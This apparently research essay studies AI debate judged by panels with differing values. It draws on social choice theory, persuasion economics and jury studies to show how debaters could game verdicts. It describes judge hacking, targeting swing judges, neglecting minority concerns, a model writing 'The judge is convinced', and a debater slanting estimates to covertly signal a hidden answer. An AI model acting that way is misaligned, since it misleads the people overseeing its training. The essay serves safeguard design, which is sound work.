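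People can reach this kind of agreement at different levels of generality. The drafters of a constitution may agree on free speech in the abstract and leave others to argue about what it protects. Judges may agree on a mid-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, but disagree about what equality ultimately requires and whether the rule permits affirmative action. They may also agree on the outcome of one case and a modest reason for it. This last kind interests Sunstein most, since judges have to decide cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that people need abstract agreements to make a constitution and agreements on particular practices to live under one.

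His main practical argument is that judges have many cases and little time, so they would decide very few if they first had to agree on a theory of liberty. He also thinks that agreement on particulars makes a divided society more stable. A judge who is outvoted loses only that case, and her colleagues show her respect by not attacking her deepest commitments unnecessarily. The law can also change more easily as moral beliefs change if the court hasn't committed itself to a complete theory.

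The argument from time is probably stronger for AI debate, because training can require thousands of verdicts. Mutual respect matters on a council whose members meet every month, but much less among paid raters who never meet.

The political philosopher John Rawls had proposed a different kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In it, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. They accept the principles as morally right, so they would keep to them even if their own side became strong enough to impose its views. Sunstein says that Rawls is more interested in people who can agree on abstractions despite disagreeing about particulars, while he himself is interested in the reverse case.

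All five judges might agree that a city may restrict movement only to prevent serious harm to others. That would be a small overlapping consensus, but they could still split three to two on whether exhaust fumes are harmful enough for a ban. The three supporters of the ban, by contrast, agree on the verdict but may share no principle that justifies it.

### What a shared verdict covers

Judges 1, 2 and 3 could all sign a statement that the health gain justifies the ban's costs. Judge 1 would sign because she gives health the most weight. Judge 2 gives freedom as much weight as health and supports the ban only because its effect on health is larger than its effect on freedom. Judge 3 worries more than the other two about poorer commuters but finds the burden on them tolerable.

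Their agreement decides the question of the ban. It also decides any proposal that is at least as good as the ban in every respect, because no judge gives a consideration negative weight. For example, the version with free bus passes has the same effects on health and freedom and is better for poorer commuters, so all three supporters must still say yes. But if a proposal is better than the ban in one respect and worse in another, the earlier verdict doesn't determine the answer.

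Suppose the council asks the panel about two more measures. One is a citywide weekend ban on cars, with effects of +5 on health, −5 on freedom and −1 for the burden on poorer commuters. The other is a daily charge on older, dirtier cars. Its effects are +5, −1 and −6, because people could still drive, but poorer commuters own most of these cars.

| Judge | Original ban | Weekend ban | Charge on older cars |
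|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −2.6 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
| 5 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
| Majority verdict | Adopt | Reject | Reject |

Both new measures fail by three votes to two. Judges 2 and 3 were in the original majority, but Judge 2 votes against the weekend ban because of freedom, and Judge 3 votes against the charge because of the burden. Neither judge has changed her values or gone back on anything she signed. The council would have been wrong to take the first verdict to mean that health comes first.

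### Dworkin's objection

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that it isn't enough for each court decision to be defensible on its own. He thought the law should also treat people according to one coherent set of principles, a virtue he called integrity. One of his examples is a "checkerboard" law that makes abortion a crime for women born in even years but not for women born in odd years. This would be an even compromise between the two sides of the abortion debate, but no principle could justify treating the two groups of women differently. On this view, judges who leave their principles unstated risk contradicting themselves from one case to the next without anyone noticing.

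The panel's silence could hide a contradiction of this kind. Suppose the council proposes the weekend ban and the charge on older cars as a package, and their effects add up. Judges 1, 2 and 3 score the package at 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, so the panel adopts it by three votes to two, even though it rejected each measure on its own. No single set of weights could justify all three verdicts, because two negative scores cannot add up to a positive one.

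Sunstein presents incompletely theorized agreements as a challenge to accounts of law like Dworkin's in *Law's Empire*. Dworkin illustrates his theory with an imaginary judge, Hercules, who has superhuman skill and as much time as he needs. Real courts consist of several people who disagree and have to decide quickly, and Sunstein thinks grand theories are too demanding for them. He grants that incompletely theorized agreements have disadvantages, and he doesn't forbid theory, but he advises judges to use the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case.

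This reply works as a defence of busy courts, but it doesn't remove the contradiction in the panel's record. Judges who follow Sunstein's advice would have a reason to discuss principles once they saw the three verdicts together, so somebody has to keep the record and check it. Asking each judge to have a theory wouldn't be enough either, because every judge on this panel already has a complete and consistent one, namely her weights. The contradiction appears only when the panel combines their votes.

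### What a system can learn from a bare verdict

The verdict in an AI debate becomes a reward, and nobody argues afterwards about what it stands for, as lawyers can for years about an old court decision. Suppose the debater in favour of the original ban argues that cleaner air will prevent asthma and that few poor residents drive into the centre. If it wins, it receives the same reward whichever argument persuaded the judges. Training then reinforces both arguments, along with the debater's tone and anything else in the winning transcript. How the trained system answers new questions (its generalisation) depends on which of these features it has learned to rely on.

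A rough calculation shows how little one verdict reveals about a panel's values. If every combination of the three weights is equally likely at the start, 45% of them support the original ban, and the panel's verdict rules out the rest. Of the combinations that remain, 89% support the weekend ban and 72% support the charge on older cars. A system that inferred the panel's values from the first verdict would predict "adopt" for both new measures and be wrong both times. More verdicts would usually narrow the range of possible weights, but once the record includes the package, no combination fits the whole record.

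One remedy is to collect the judges' reasons too, by having the panel vote on each step of the argument. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that cycles and strategic behaviour may arise when judges with different rationales each want their own to become law, but he does not pursue this. Voting on each step also has a simpler problem, which arises even when every judge votes honestly.

### The discursive dilemma

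The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this difficulty in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses one of their examples, in which a court must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but that the defendant didn't break it. Another thinks the contract was invalid, but that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. The third accepts both claims. Each claim therefore has a majority, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

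The same thing can happen with the car ban. Suppose a new panel, again labelled A, B and C, uses a two-part test. To adopt the ban, a judge must believe both that the health gain outweighs the lost freedom and that the burden on poorer commuters is acceptable. A judge who finds the burden unacceptable must therefore reject the ban, however large the health gain, whereas if the judge were adding up weighted effects, a large enough health gain could make up for any burden.

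| Judge | Health gain outweighs lost freedom? | Burden acceptable? | Adopt the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel adopts the ban if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but rejects the ban if it votes on the conclusion directly. All three judges have reasoned correctly from their own views, but the majority opinions in the bottom row contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

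The two methods can disagree even when the vote on the verdict is unanimous. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different premise, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises would commit them to a sacrifice that none of them supports.

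If three judges answered the two car-ban questions by tossing coins, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%. Larger panels can make it more likely. Suppose 60% of people accept each premise, and a person's answer to one is unrelated to her answer to the other. Then only 36% accept both. A large panel drawn from this population will almost certainly accept each premise and reject the conclusion. If the two premises have equal support, the same conflict arises whenever that support is between 50% and about 71%.

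### The impossibility theorem and the ways around it

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with some other rule would not solve the problem in general. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims and the combination of those claims. No procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual judgments, provided each person's own judgments are rational (universal domain).
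- It treats all the judges alike (anonymity).
- It treats all the claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same result (systematicity).
- The group's judgments are themselves rational. They answer every question, never contradict each other, and include whatever follows from them.

The panel of A, B and C shows why. Two judges accept the health premise, two accept the burden premise, and two accept that the premises do not both hold. A procedure that treats all judges alike and all claims alike can depend only on how many judges support each claim, so it must accept all three claims or reject all three. The panel contradicts itself either way, because accepting all three claims is inconsistent, and rejecting all three means rejecting each premise while also saying that both hold.

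A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. It may not need universal domain if its members' views are similar enough in structure. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majority voting is consistent when the judges can be lined up so that, on every claim, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents at the other. With an odd number of judges, the majority's views are then exactly those of the middle judge. Judges A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. Only A accepts the conclusion, so putting her in the middle leaves an opponent on each side. If B or C is in the middle, one of the premises has an opponent between two supporters.

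List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring people's views into line, though they note doubts about this. The group could also give up anonymity by letting a chair decide whenever the majorities conflict. List and Pettit compare this with the authority of company directors, who can keep a company's commitments consistent but may still face a shareholder revolt.

Requiring larger majorities also works, but it leaves some questions unanswered. With *k* claims to decide, the panel's judgments cannot contradict each other if each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges. The car ban involves three claims (the two premises and the conclusion), so each needs more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the judges can then disagree with any one accepted claim. Even if no judge disagrees with more than one, at least one judge must agree with every claim the panel accepts.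 Because her views are consistent, the panel's are too. On a panel of three, however, more than two-thirds means all three, so A, B and C would reach no conclusion on any of the claims.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Voting on premises gives up systematicity, because the panel votes on some claims and derives the others. The method is attractive for AI debates because it produces a verdict with matching reasons. Training can then reward an argument for a step that the panel accepted.

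Voting on the premises also works well when they are factual. Suppose both premises are true and each judge has an independent 70% chance of being right about each one. A judge reaches the correct conclusion only if she gets both right, which happens 49% of the time. A large panel that votes on the conclusion will therefore probably get it wrong, while one that votes on each premise will almost certainly get both right and then draw the correct conclusion.

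That argument doesn't apply when the judges differ about values. Judge B's view that the burden on poorer commuters is unacceptable is not a mistake that her colleagues' votes could correct. If the panel votes on each premise separately, Judge B's objection loses on one and Judge C's on the other, even though the two of them form a majority against the ban. Taking the median of each weight separately had the same defect.

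Voting on premises also gives Judge B a reason to vote dishonestly. If she says that the health gain does not outweigh the lost freedom, that premise fails by two votes to one and the panel rejects the ban, as she wants. When the panel votes only on the conclusion, she gains nothing by voting dishonestly.

List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to tell premises from conclusions, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Judge B, for example, might be surest that the ban is wrong and work back from there to the reasons. So if the panel votes on premises, whoever writes the list of questions can affect the verdict.

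Voting only on the conclusion is close to what Sunstein recommends, and it spares the panel from announcing reasons that contradict its verdict. Over a series of cases, though, the panel's verdicts can still contradict one another. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier votes require the cut, but there may be no majority for it.

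### When judges see only the smallest disputed claim

Some designs for AI debate progressively narrow the argument. One debater gives an answer and the steps that support it. The opponent attacks the step that looks weakest, the two argue about that step, and the judges rule only on the smallest claim still in dispute instead of assessing the whole argument. For a single consistent judge, this shortcut does not change the answer as long as the debaters argue well and she accepts that the conclusion follows from the steps. If she would reject the conclusion, she must also reject at least one of the steps, and a skilled opponent can find it.

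For a panel, narrowing the argument resembles voting on premises, and the opponent may find no single step that a majority would reject. Suppose a debater tells Judges A, B and C that the ban passes both parts of their test. If the opponent disputes the health premise, Judges A and B side with the ban. If the opponent disputes the burden premise, Judges A and C do. The ban wins either way, although two of the three judges would reject it in a vote on the whole question. Drawing one judge at random for each ruling does not help, because the debater defending the ban would win with probability 2/3 on either premise but only 1/3 on the whole question.

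The opponent could win if the rules let it put the combined claim to the panel, because only Judge A thinks the ban passes both parts of the test. The verdict therefore depends on whether the designer treats the combined claim as small enough for the judges to rule on directly. One way to allow this is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, in which debaters estimate how many people would agree with a claim. The opponent could estimate that one judge in three accepts both premises, and the panel could confirm it. But the judges would then have to consider both premises together, so narrowing would save less effort. A designer could keep much of the saving by letting the debaters narrow their factual disputes and then asking the judges to vote on the value question as a whole.

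## How debaters would argue before a divided panel

Training rewards a debater for winning the panel's verdict, so the debater gains nothing by persuading a judge whose vote won't affect it. If the panel decides on the car ban by majority rule, the debater against the ban already has the votes of Judges 4 and 5 and needs one more. Judge 2, with her score of 0.4, is the easiest to win over. If the debater persuades her to move 0.05 of her weight from health to freedom, her score becomes (6 × 0.35) − (4 × 0.45) − (2 × 0.20) = −0.1, and the panel rejects the ban.

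Moving 0.01 of weight from health to freedom lowers any judge's score by 0.1, so Judge 2 changes sides after a shift of just over 0.04, Judge 3 after just over 0.06 and Judge 1 after just over 0.09. Few people could state their own values that precisely. The debater against the ban can therefore look for arguments that make the loss of freedom seem a little worse to Judge 2, and its opponent has to spend time keeping her vote. For the same reason, lawyers have long written for the swing justice on the US Supreme Court.

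### The median voter theorem

Elections create a similar incentive. Political scientists use the name "median voter theorem" for Black's result that, when preferences are single-peaked, the median favourite wins every straight vote. Anthony Downs applied the same reasoning to political parties in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). If voters' views lie along a line and two parties care only about winning, both move towards the median voter, because the party further from her loses her vote and the votes of everyone beyond her.

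Debaters can move like this only if they choose their own answers. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) divide a debate into an answering phase, in which both debaters pick answers simultaneously, and an argumentation phase, in which they take turns defending them. If the debaters can foresee how the argument over any two answers would end, choosing an answer is itself a game.

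The median voter theorem predicts how that game ends for the daily charge on cars. The five judges favour 0, 2, 8, 10 and 15 euros. If one debater answers 10, the other can answer 8 and win the votes of the three judges who want 8 or less. No answer beats 8, so two well-trained debaters would both open with it, and anyone who later asked the trained system the question would get the median judge's answer.

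The analogy only partly holds in the argumentation phase. A candidate who is behind in the polls can adopt a more popular policy, but a debater that has to oppose the ban can change only its emphasis and framing, such as which effects it describes first and in what detail. Downs's parties also move towards voters whose preferences stay fixed, whereas a debater tries to persuade the judges to accept an answer it cannot change. If the facts were settled and Judge 2's weights could not change, no speech would alter her vote, and the debater opposing the ban would lose.

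### Which judges matter under the other rules

Under unanimity, with no ban as the default, the debater for the ban must win over both judges who oppose it and keep the other three. Judge 4 would have to move about 0.26 of her weight from freedom to health, and Judge 5 about 0.225 from burden to health. Judge 5 could also change sides by moving 0.18 from freedom to health, a smaller shift because the ban does more damage to freedom than to poorer commuters. The debater might therefore do better to talk to Judge 5 about freedom, although she cares most about the burden. The opposing debater needs to keep only one of the two judges. Under a four-fifths rule, the debater for the ban needs to win over only one of them, and would probably choose Judge 5 and ignore Judge 4.

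When the panel averages its scores, a change in any judge's score affects the result. The five scores add up to −2.5, so the debater for the ban needs the judges to move a combined total of just over 0.25 of weight from freedom to health. The best target is the judge who is easiest to move, and that could be Judge 1, who already supports the ban. If she alone moved 0.26, the panel would adopt the ban even though no judge had changed sides.

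If a panel of five draws one judge at random after the debate to decide the winner, each judge a debater wins over adds one-fifth to its chance of winning. The debater then has a reason to keep trying to persuade the other judges after it has won over three.

So far we have assumed that the debaters know each judge's exact score. Suppose instead that a debater can only estimate the scores, with errors that are independent across judges and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A small push on any judge's score might then decide the verdict. The table shows how much the same small push on each judge would help the ban's advocate, relative to a push on Judge 2, which counts as 1 under every rule.

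| Verdict rule | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| One judge at random | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanimity to adopt | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

The random draw is much closer to majority rule than it first appears. Debaters must consider the whole panel, but a push on Judge 4 helps them only 0.04 times as much as a push on Judge 2, because Judge 4 is so unlikely to change sides. She is the most important judge only when the decision must be unanimous.

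### Economic models of persuading a group

Economists have modeled how an interested party persuades a group. In the three single-persuader models below, the members' values are fixed, the persuader controls the evidence about facts, and nobody argues back.

In "Consensus Building" (2007), Bernard Caillaud and Jean Tirole study a sponsor who needs a committee to approve a project. Each member is unsure whether the project would benefit her, and finding out takes effort. The sponsor decides which members to give detailed information, and does best to start with key members whose support will persuade others. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The sponsor benefits when members' interests are more alike, because members can then infer more from one another's approval.

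In "Persuading Voters" (2016), Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara model a politician who designs a study whose results all the voters see. Under majority rule, she can design it so that different results win over different majorities, and a majority of voters may end up worse off than they would have been without her influence. For example, suppose a council wants to build a noisy bus depot in one of three neighbourhoods, each equally likely. A voter from each neighbourhood gains 1 if the depot goes elsewhere and loses 3 if it comes to hers. Before anyone knows the site, each voter expects (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 3) = −1/3 and votes no. If the politician publishes a study that names the site, the two voters who escape the depot vote yes. The plan then passes wherever the site is, and each voter loses 1/3 on average. If the vote had to be unanimous, the voter who gets the depot would block it.

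"Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent" (2018), by Arjada Bardhi and Yingni Guo, studies a persuader who needs every voter to approve a project. The voters' interests are related but not identical, and some voters need more convincing than others. If the evidence for each voter can depend on how the project affects everyone, the persuader gives the most demanding voters just enough reason to approve, while the voters who are easier to convince gain from the decision. If the evidence for each voter can concern only her own interests, some voters approve without learning anything, some learn part of the truth and some learn all of it. The most demanding voters get high-quality information.

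Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica add rival persuaders in "Competition in Persuasion" (2017). Several persuaders choose what evidence to produce for one decision-maker, and any of them can add to what the others reveal. Under these conditions, more competition can't reduce the information they reveal. If two persuaders want exactly opposite outcomes, they generally reveal everything relevant, because each wants to show whatever the other would hide.

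### What changes with two debaters and settled facts

The parts of these models that involve private information mostly don't apply to an AI debate. All the judges read the same transcript, so a debater can't give Judge 4 better information than Judge 2, or tell them different things. Once the facts are settled, a judge also learns nothing about the ban's consequences from another judge's vote. A persuasion cascade could still start if the judges voted one after another or talked before voting, but only by making a judge doubt her own weights.

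The verdict rule still affects which judges a debater targets. Unanimity makes the most demanding judges decisive, while majority rule lets a debater choose the winning group that is easiest to persuade. Alonso and Câmara's warning also still applies. In the depot example, an opponent could not have helped the voters by revealing more, because the politician's study had already told them everything. The plan passed because well-informed voters used majority rule.

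Gentzkow and Kamenica's result is reassuring while the facts are in dispute, as long as the judges can take in everything the debaters reveal. Kovařík and Carey model a judge who can process only a fixed number of pieces of evidence. Each debater uses its share on the true facts that help it most. When a panel decides by majority rule, those will mostly be facts that matter to Judge 2. If the debaters never establish what the ban does to poorer commuters, Judge 5 has no settled fact to apply her largest weight to.

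No similar result guarantees that competition cancels out framing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people who each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: an early claim to anchor the reader, extra length, logical fallacies or technical jargon. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The devices shifted judgments towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the story's evidence stayed the same. The study was too small to show that any one device worked on its own.

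The result probably overstates the effect of an average speech, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the trick. The study shows that having an opponent doesn't automatically neutralise rhetoric, but it didn't test whether an opponent who noticed the rhetoric could neutralise it.

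### When tailoring does harm

A debater that studies its judges may simply be finding out what they care about. If the debaters can amend the car ban, one of them can add free bus passes. All five judges prefer that version to the plain ban. A debater looking for safer support from Judge 2, whose score rises from 0.4 to 1.2, also ends up meeting Judge 5's main concern. (The example ignores what the passes would cost the city.)

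Debaters who look for votes in this way can also hurt a minority. Suppose the city can't afford bus passes, and a debater proposes to let people drive into the centre if they buy an expensive permit. The effect on health stays at +6 and the effect on freedom improves from −4 to −2, but the effect on poorer commuters, who can't afford the permit, worsens from −2 to −3.5.

| Judge | Original ban | Ban with paid permits |
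|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −1.8 | −2.1 |

Every judge except Judge 5 prefers the version with permits. It makes the majority for the ban more secure but leaves the people she worries about most worse off. Under majority rule, the debater would have proposed it however badly it treated poorer commuters, provided that Judges 1, 2 and 3 still supported it, so the preference of four judges out of five doesn't show that it is a fair compromise.

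When the answers are fixed, the more likely harm is that neither debater argues about the minority's concern. The debater against the ban already has Judge 5's vote, so it has little reason to develop the case about poorer commuters. The debater for the ban expects to lose her vote whatever it says, so it has little reason to reply. The panel then decides from a transcript mostly about freedom and health, and a system trained on many such debates learns to leave out poorer commuters.

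It is harder to decide when an attempt to change Judge 2's weights is objectionable. A debater might remind her that she opposed a similar restriction last year, and she might agree that she had been inconsistent. Or it might tell her one vivid story after another about stranded drivers until freedom feels more important to her. Her score falls below zero in both cases, so the debater gets the same reward. One reasonable test is whether she would still endorse the change if she knew why the debater had chosen the argument, but somebody would have to ask her before the answer could be used in training.

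Holland and colleagues show that debaters would have this kind of freedom even if they always told the truth and the verdict was always correct. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Similarly, the car ban's advocate could prove the health benefit using only asthma figures from the streets around one delivery company's depot. The judges might reach the same verdict on the ban but start next month's debate about delivery vans with their opinions already partly formed.

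Holland and colleagues work this out for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, where a debater can still win if its probability estimates are slightly off. Their debater uses this tolerance to signal the answer to a second, hidden question. It raises every estimate by Δ if the answer is yes and lowers every estimate by Δ if the answer is no. As long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is about 150 times the sensitivity measure *K*, the debater's chance of winning barely changes. The transcript's information about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the transcript reveals nearly the whole answer.

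These figures make the attack look slow. At *K* = 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2400, and Δ² times the number of rounds reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The proof shows that ensuring correct verdicts doesn't control everything a debate conveys, but it doesn't show that a short debate could leak much this way. A debater writing ordinary prose has far more choices than one reporting probabilities, and the model doesn't cover those extra choices.

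As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a persistent slant over the last *W* rounds as well as an error in a single round. The check catches a slant of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so with a window of 256 rounds it catches slants as small as 1/(16*d*). A debater with such a slant wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater who is right still wins at least 3 times in 5. Catching a slant half as large takes a window four times as long, which adds to the judge's work.

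A designer could apply the idea to panels by reviewing many debates together and recording how much attention each side gives to each consideration. A debater that mentioned poorer commuters in only one of fifty speeches would stand out, even though no single speech was misleading. But Holland and colleagues' check compares the debater's estimates with measured human judgments. There is no equivalent measurement of how much attention poorer commuters deserve, so the designer would have to set that standard herself.

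The worry is also greater on a value question than in Holland and colleagues' model, where the verdict can still be correct when a debater pursues its hidden aim. The verdict on the car ban depends on the judges' weights, so a debater can decide the outcome by choosing which true arguments to make.

### Judge hacking and diverse juries

Researchers call it judge hacking when an AI system learns to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs instead of giving better answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. In their experiments, a model without an opponent learned to write comments such as "The judge is convinced".

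Human judges have weaknesses too, including belief bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) notes that prior beliefs can mislead even people whose general view is correct. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may find it hard to judge a claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a jury of different judges might prevent this. If one judge is easily impressed by jargon and another by length, a single trick won't work on both. A jury whose members all share the same bias lacks this protection.

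When opinion is near an even split, adding judges who share a bias can magnify its effect. Suppose that 60% of possible judges would support the car ban, and that a rhetorical trick lowers this to 51.4%, a shift as large as the average one in Liu and colleagues' study. With one judge, the ban's chance of passing falls by 8.6 points. With a majority vote of five independent judges, it falls from 68.3% to 52.6%, or almost 16 points, and with 25 judges it falls from 84.6% to about 56%, or about 29 points.

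The proposal leaves open how far to trust judges' reported confidence, what kind of diversity helps, whether judges should deliberate, and whether human and AI judges should sit together. Carro and colleagues ran first tests of all four questions, with mixed results. Voudouris and colleagues also stress the worst case, because a debater may be able to steer the argument towards whichever claim the panel judges badly. A panel that does well on average could therefore still be easy to exploit. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' tests argued fixed statements, so they could not look for such claims.

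Choosing judges with different values also makes close votes more likely, and each judge's weaknesses matter more in a close vote. On a factual question that all five judges would otherwise get right, a debater has to mislead three of them, which takes three different tricks if the judges have different weaknesses. On the car ban, the panel splits three to two without any tricks, so the debater against the ban needs only one that works on Judge 2.

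One response is to have several judges with each set of values. A panel of 25 might include five people who weigh things as Judge 2 does but differ in background and temperament. The ban would then lead by 15 votes to 10, and the debater opposing it would have to win over three of the 15 supporters. The designer would need to know candidates' values before choosing judges, and to decide how many places each set of values deserves.

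### Three safeguards

The first safeguard is to keep the panel's membership secret. Suppose the city draws five judges from a large pool in which people like each of the original five are equally common, and the debaters know the pool but not the panel. The ban starts with 60% support in the pool and a 0.683 chance of winning a majority on the panel. If the ban's opponent wins over everyone like Judge 2, support falls to 40% and the ban's chance falls to 0.317. If the opponent also wins over everyone like Judge 3, the chance falls to 0.058, although Judge 3's extra vote would not have changed the verdict on the known panel. The ban's advocate can raise the chance from 0.683 to 0.942 by winning over everyone like Judge 5, whose vote would not have changed the verdict on the known panel either.

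Secrecy therefore gives the debaters reason to address more of the judges, although people like Judge 2 remain the easiest for the ban's opponent to win over. Uncertainty about the judges' views has a similar effect. If the standard deviation of a debater's errors in estimating the scores rises from 1 to 3, the value of a push on Judge 4 under majority rule rises from 0.03 to 0.7 of the value of a push on Judge 2.

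Over thousands of training debates, however, debaters can learn what the pool of judges is like from the verdicts alone. Secrecy protects individual judges better than it protects the pool, since a debater can't exploit one judge's fondness for jargon if it doesn't know she is on the panel. It gives little protection when the same AI model judges every debate. Carro and colleagues didn't tell their debaters beforehand what the judges believed, but they also didn't train the debaters on the verdicts, so their experiments don't show whether training would defeat the secrecy.

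A second safeguard is to draw the deciding judge at random after the debate, so that nobody can tailor a speech to that judge. But the debaters still have little reason to address Judge 4 if they know roughly what she thinks, and a lottery sometimes lets the minority win. A designer who only wants debaters to speak to more people can instead draw a secret panel of five and keep majority rule.

The third safeguard is to have each judge state her most important concern before the closing speeches and require both debaters to answer all five. The ban's advocate could then no longer ignore poorer commuters. It might argue that few of them drive into the centre, or have to concede that the ban would hurt them. Judge 5 might well still vote against the ban, but her colleagues would have read the answer to her concern, and training would reward debaters who could give one.

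Kenton and colleagues found some indirect evidence that replies help. In their mathematics experiments, letting the first debater answer its critic raised a weakened judge's accuracy almost to the level a stronger judge had reached without the reply. The weaker judge still became less reliable as training went on, at about the same rate as the stronger one. But these debaters were replying to an opponent about mathematics, and nobody has tested replies to judges' concerns about values.

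A reply rule has two weaknesses. The first is that it reveals what the judges care about. If Judge 2 says she is torn over freedom, the ban's opponent can aim arguments about freedom at her. The designer can reduce this risk by collecting the concerns anonymously and not telling the debaters who is undecided. The second weakness is that debaters may give empty answers. Kovařík and Carey observe that a program can forbid a debater to repeat a sentence, but only a judge can tell when a debater has made an old point in new words. Somebody must similarly decide whether a reply deals with the concern. If Judge 4 decides this for her own concern, and a debater can't win while a concern is unanswered, she can block the ban by rejecting every reply. It would be safer to give the task to someone with no vote on the verdict, who would check only whether each debater had answered and leave the judges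 to decide whether they agreed.

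## Experiments with human groups that had to reach a verdict

A verdict rule affects the judges as well as the debaters, because judges may vote differently when the rule changes. They may also change one another's minds if they talk before voting. Economists and psychologists have studied both effects in human groups, mostly groups modelled on juries. Members had different information in some studies, different beliefs about the same evidence in others, and different values in a few. Only those few match the car-ban panel, whose judges accept the same facts but have different values.

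### Why a juror might vote against her own evidence

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that requiring juries to be unanimous can make wrongful convictions more likely, although people often defend the rule as protecting the innocent. In their model, each juror privately receives a clue about whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and the jurors think convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

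Suppose one juror on a jury of twelve has a clue that points to innocence. A single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so her vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict, and she should decide as though they will. If they vote as their clues point, there are eleven clues for guilt and one for innocence, and the odds of guilt are almost 4,800 to 1. She should therefore vote to convict, against her own clue.

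But every juror can reason this way. If they all voted to convict regardless of their clues, a unanimous vote would be no evidence of guilt, and a juror with an innocent clue would do better to vote to acquit. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with guilty clues always vote to convict, and jurors with innocent clues do so just often enough that neither vote is better for them, which is 82% of the time on a jury of twelve.

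The table gives the chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant under these assumptions. A majority means two votes out of three, four out of six or seven out of twelve.

| Jury size | Unanimity, everyone follows her clue | Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| 12 | under 0.0001% | 20.7% | 3.9% |

Compared with majority rule, requiring unanimity makes a jury of three less likely to convict an innocent defendant, but a jury of six or twelve more likely to. Juries of twelve also acquit 48% of guilty defendants when they must be unanimous, compared with 12% under majority rule.

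The argument holds only if jurors calculate in this way and care about nothing but the outcome. But Susannah Chen (2002) notes in *Judging the Jury Vote* that people may have other motives. A juror may, for example, think it wrong to vote for a conviction she doubts.

The problem also requires private clues. The car-ban judges learn nothing about the facts from one another's votes, so none of them has a reason to vote against her own weights. The problem could arise on a panel if each judge noticed different things in a long transcript.

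### Retrials and talking before the vote

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out two features of real trials, one of which is the mistrial. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury acquits whenever it fails to agree on a conviction. In many courts, however, an acquittal must also be unanimous, and a divided jury leads to a new trial. A juror whose clue points to innocence must then also consider the case where the other eleven vote to acquit and her vote to convict would hang the jury. In that case she wants to follow her clue. Coughlan identified conditions under which all jurors do best to vote honestly, and showed that under those conditions unanimity performs better than any other rule.

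If a panel must be unanimous to adopt the ban and otherwise rejects it, its judges are in the position of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors. If it must be unanimous for either answer and a split vote sends the debate to a new panel, they are closer to Coughlan's jurors.

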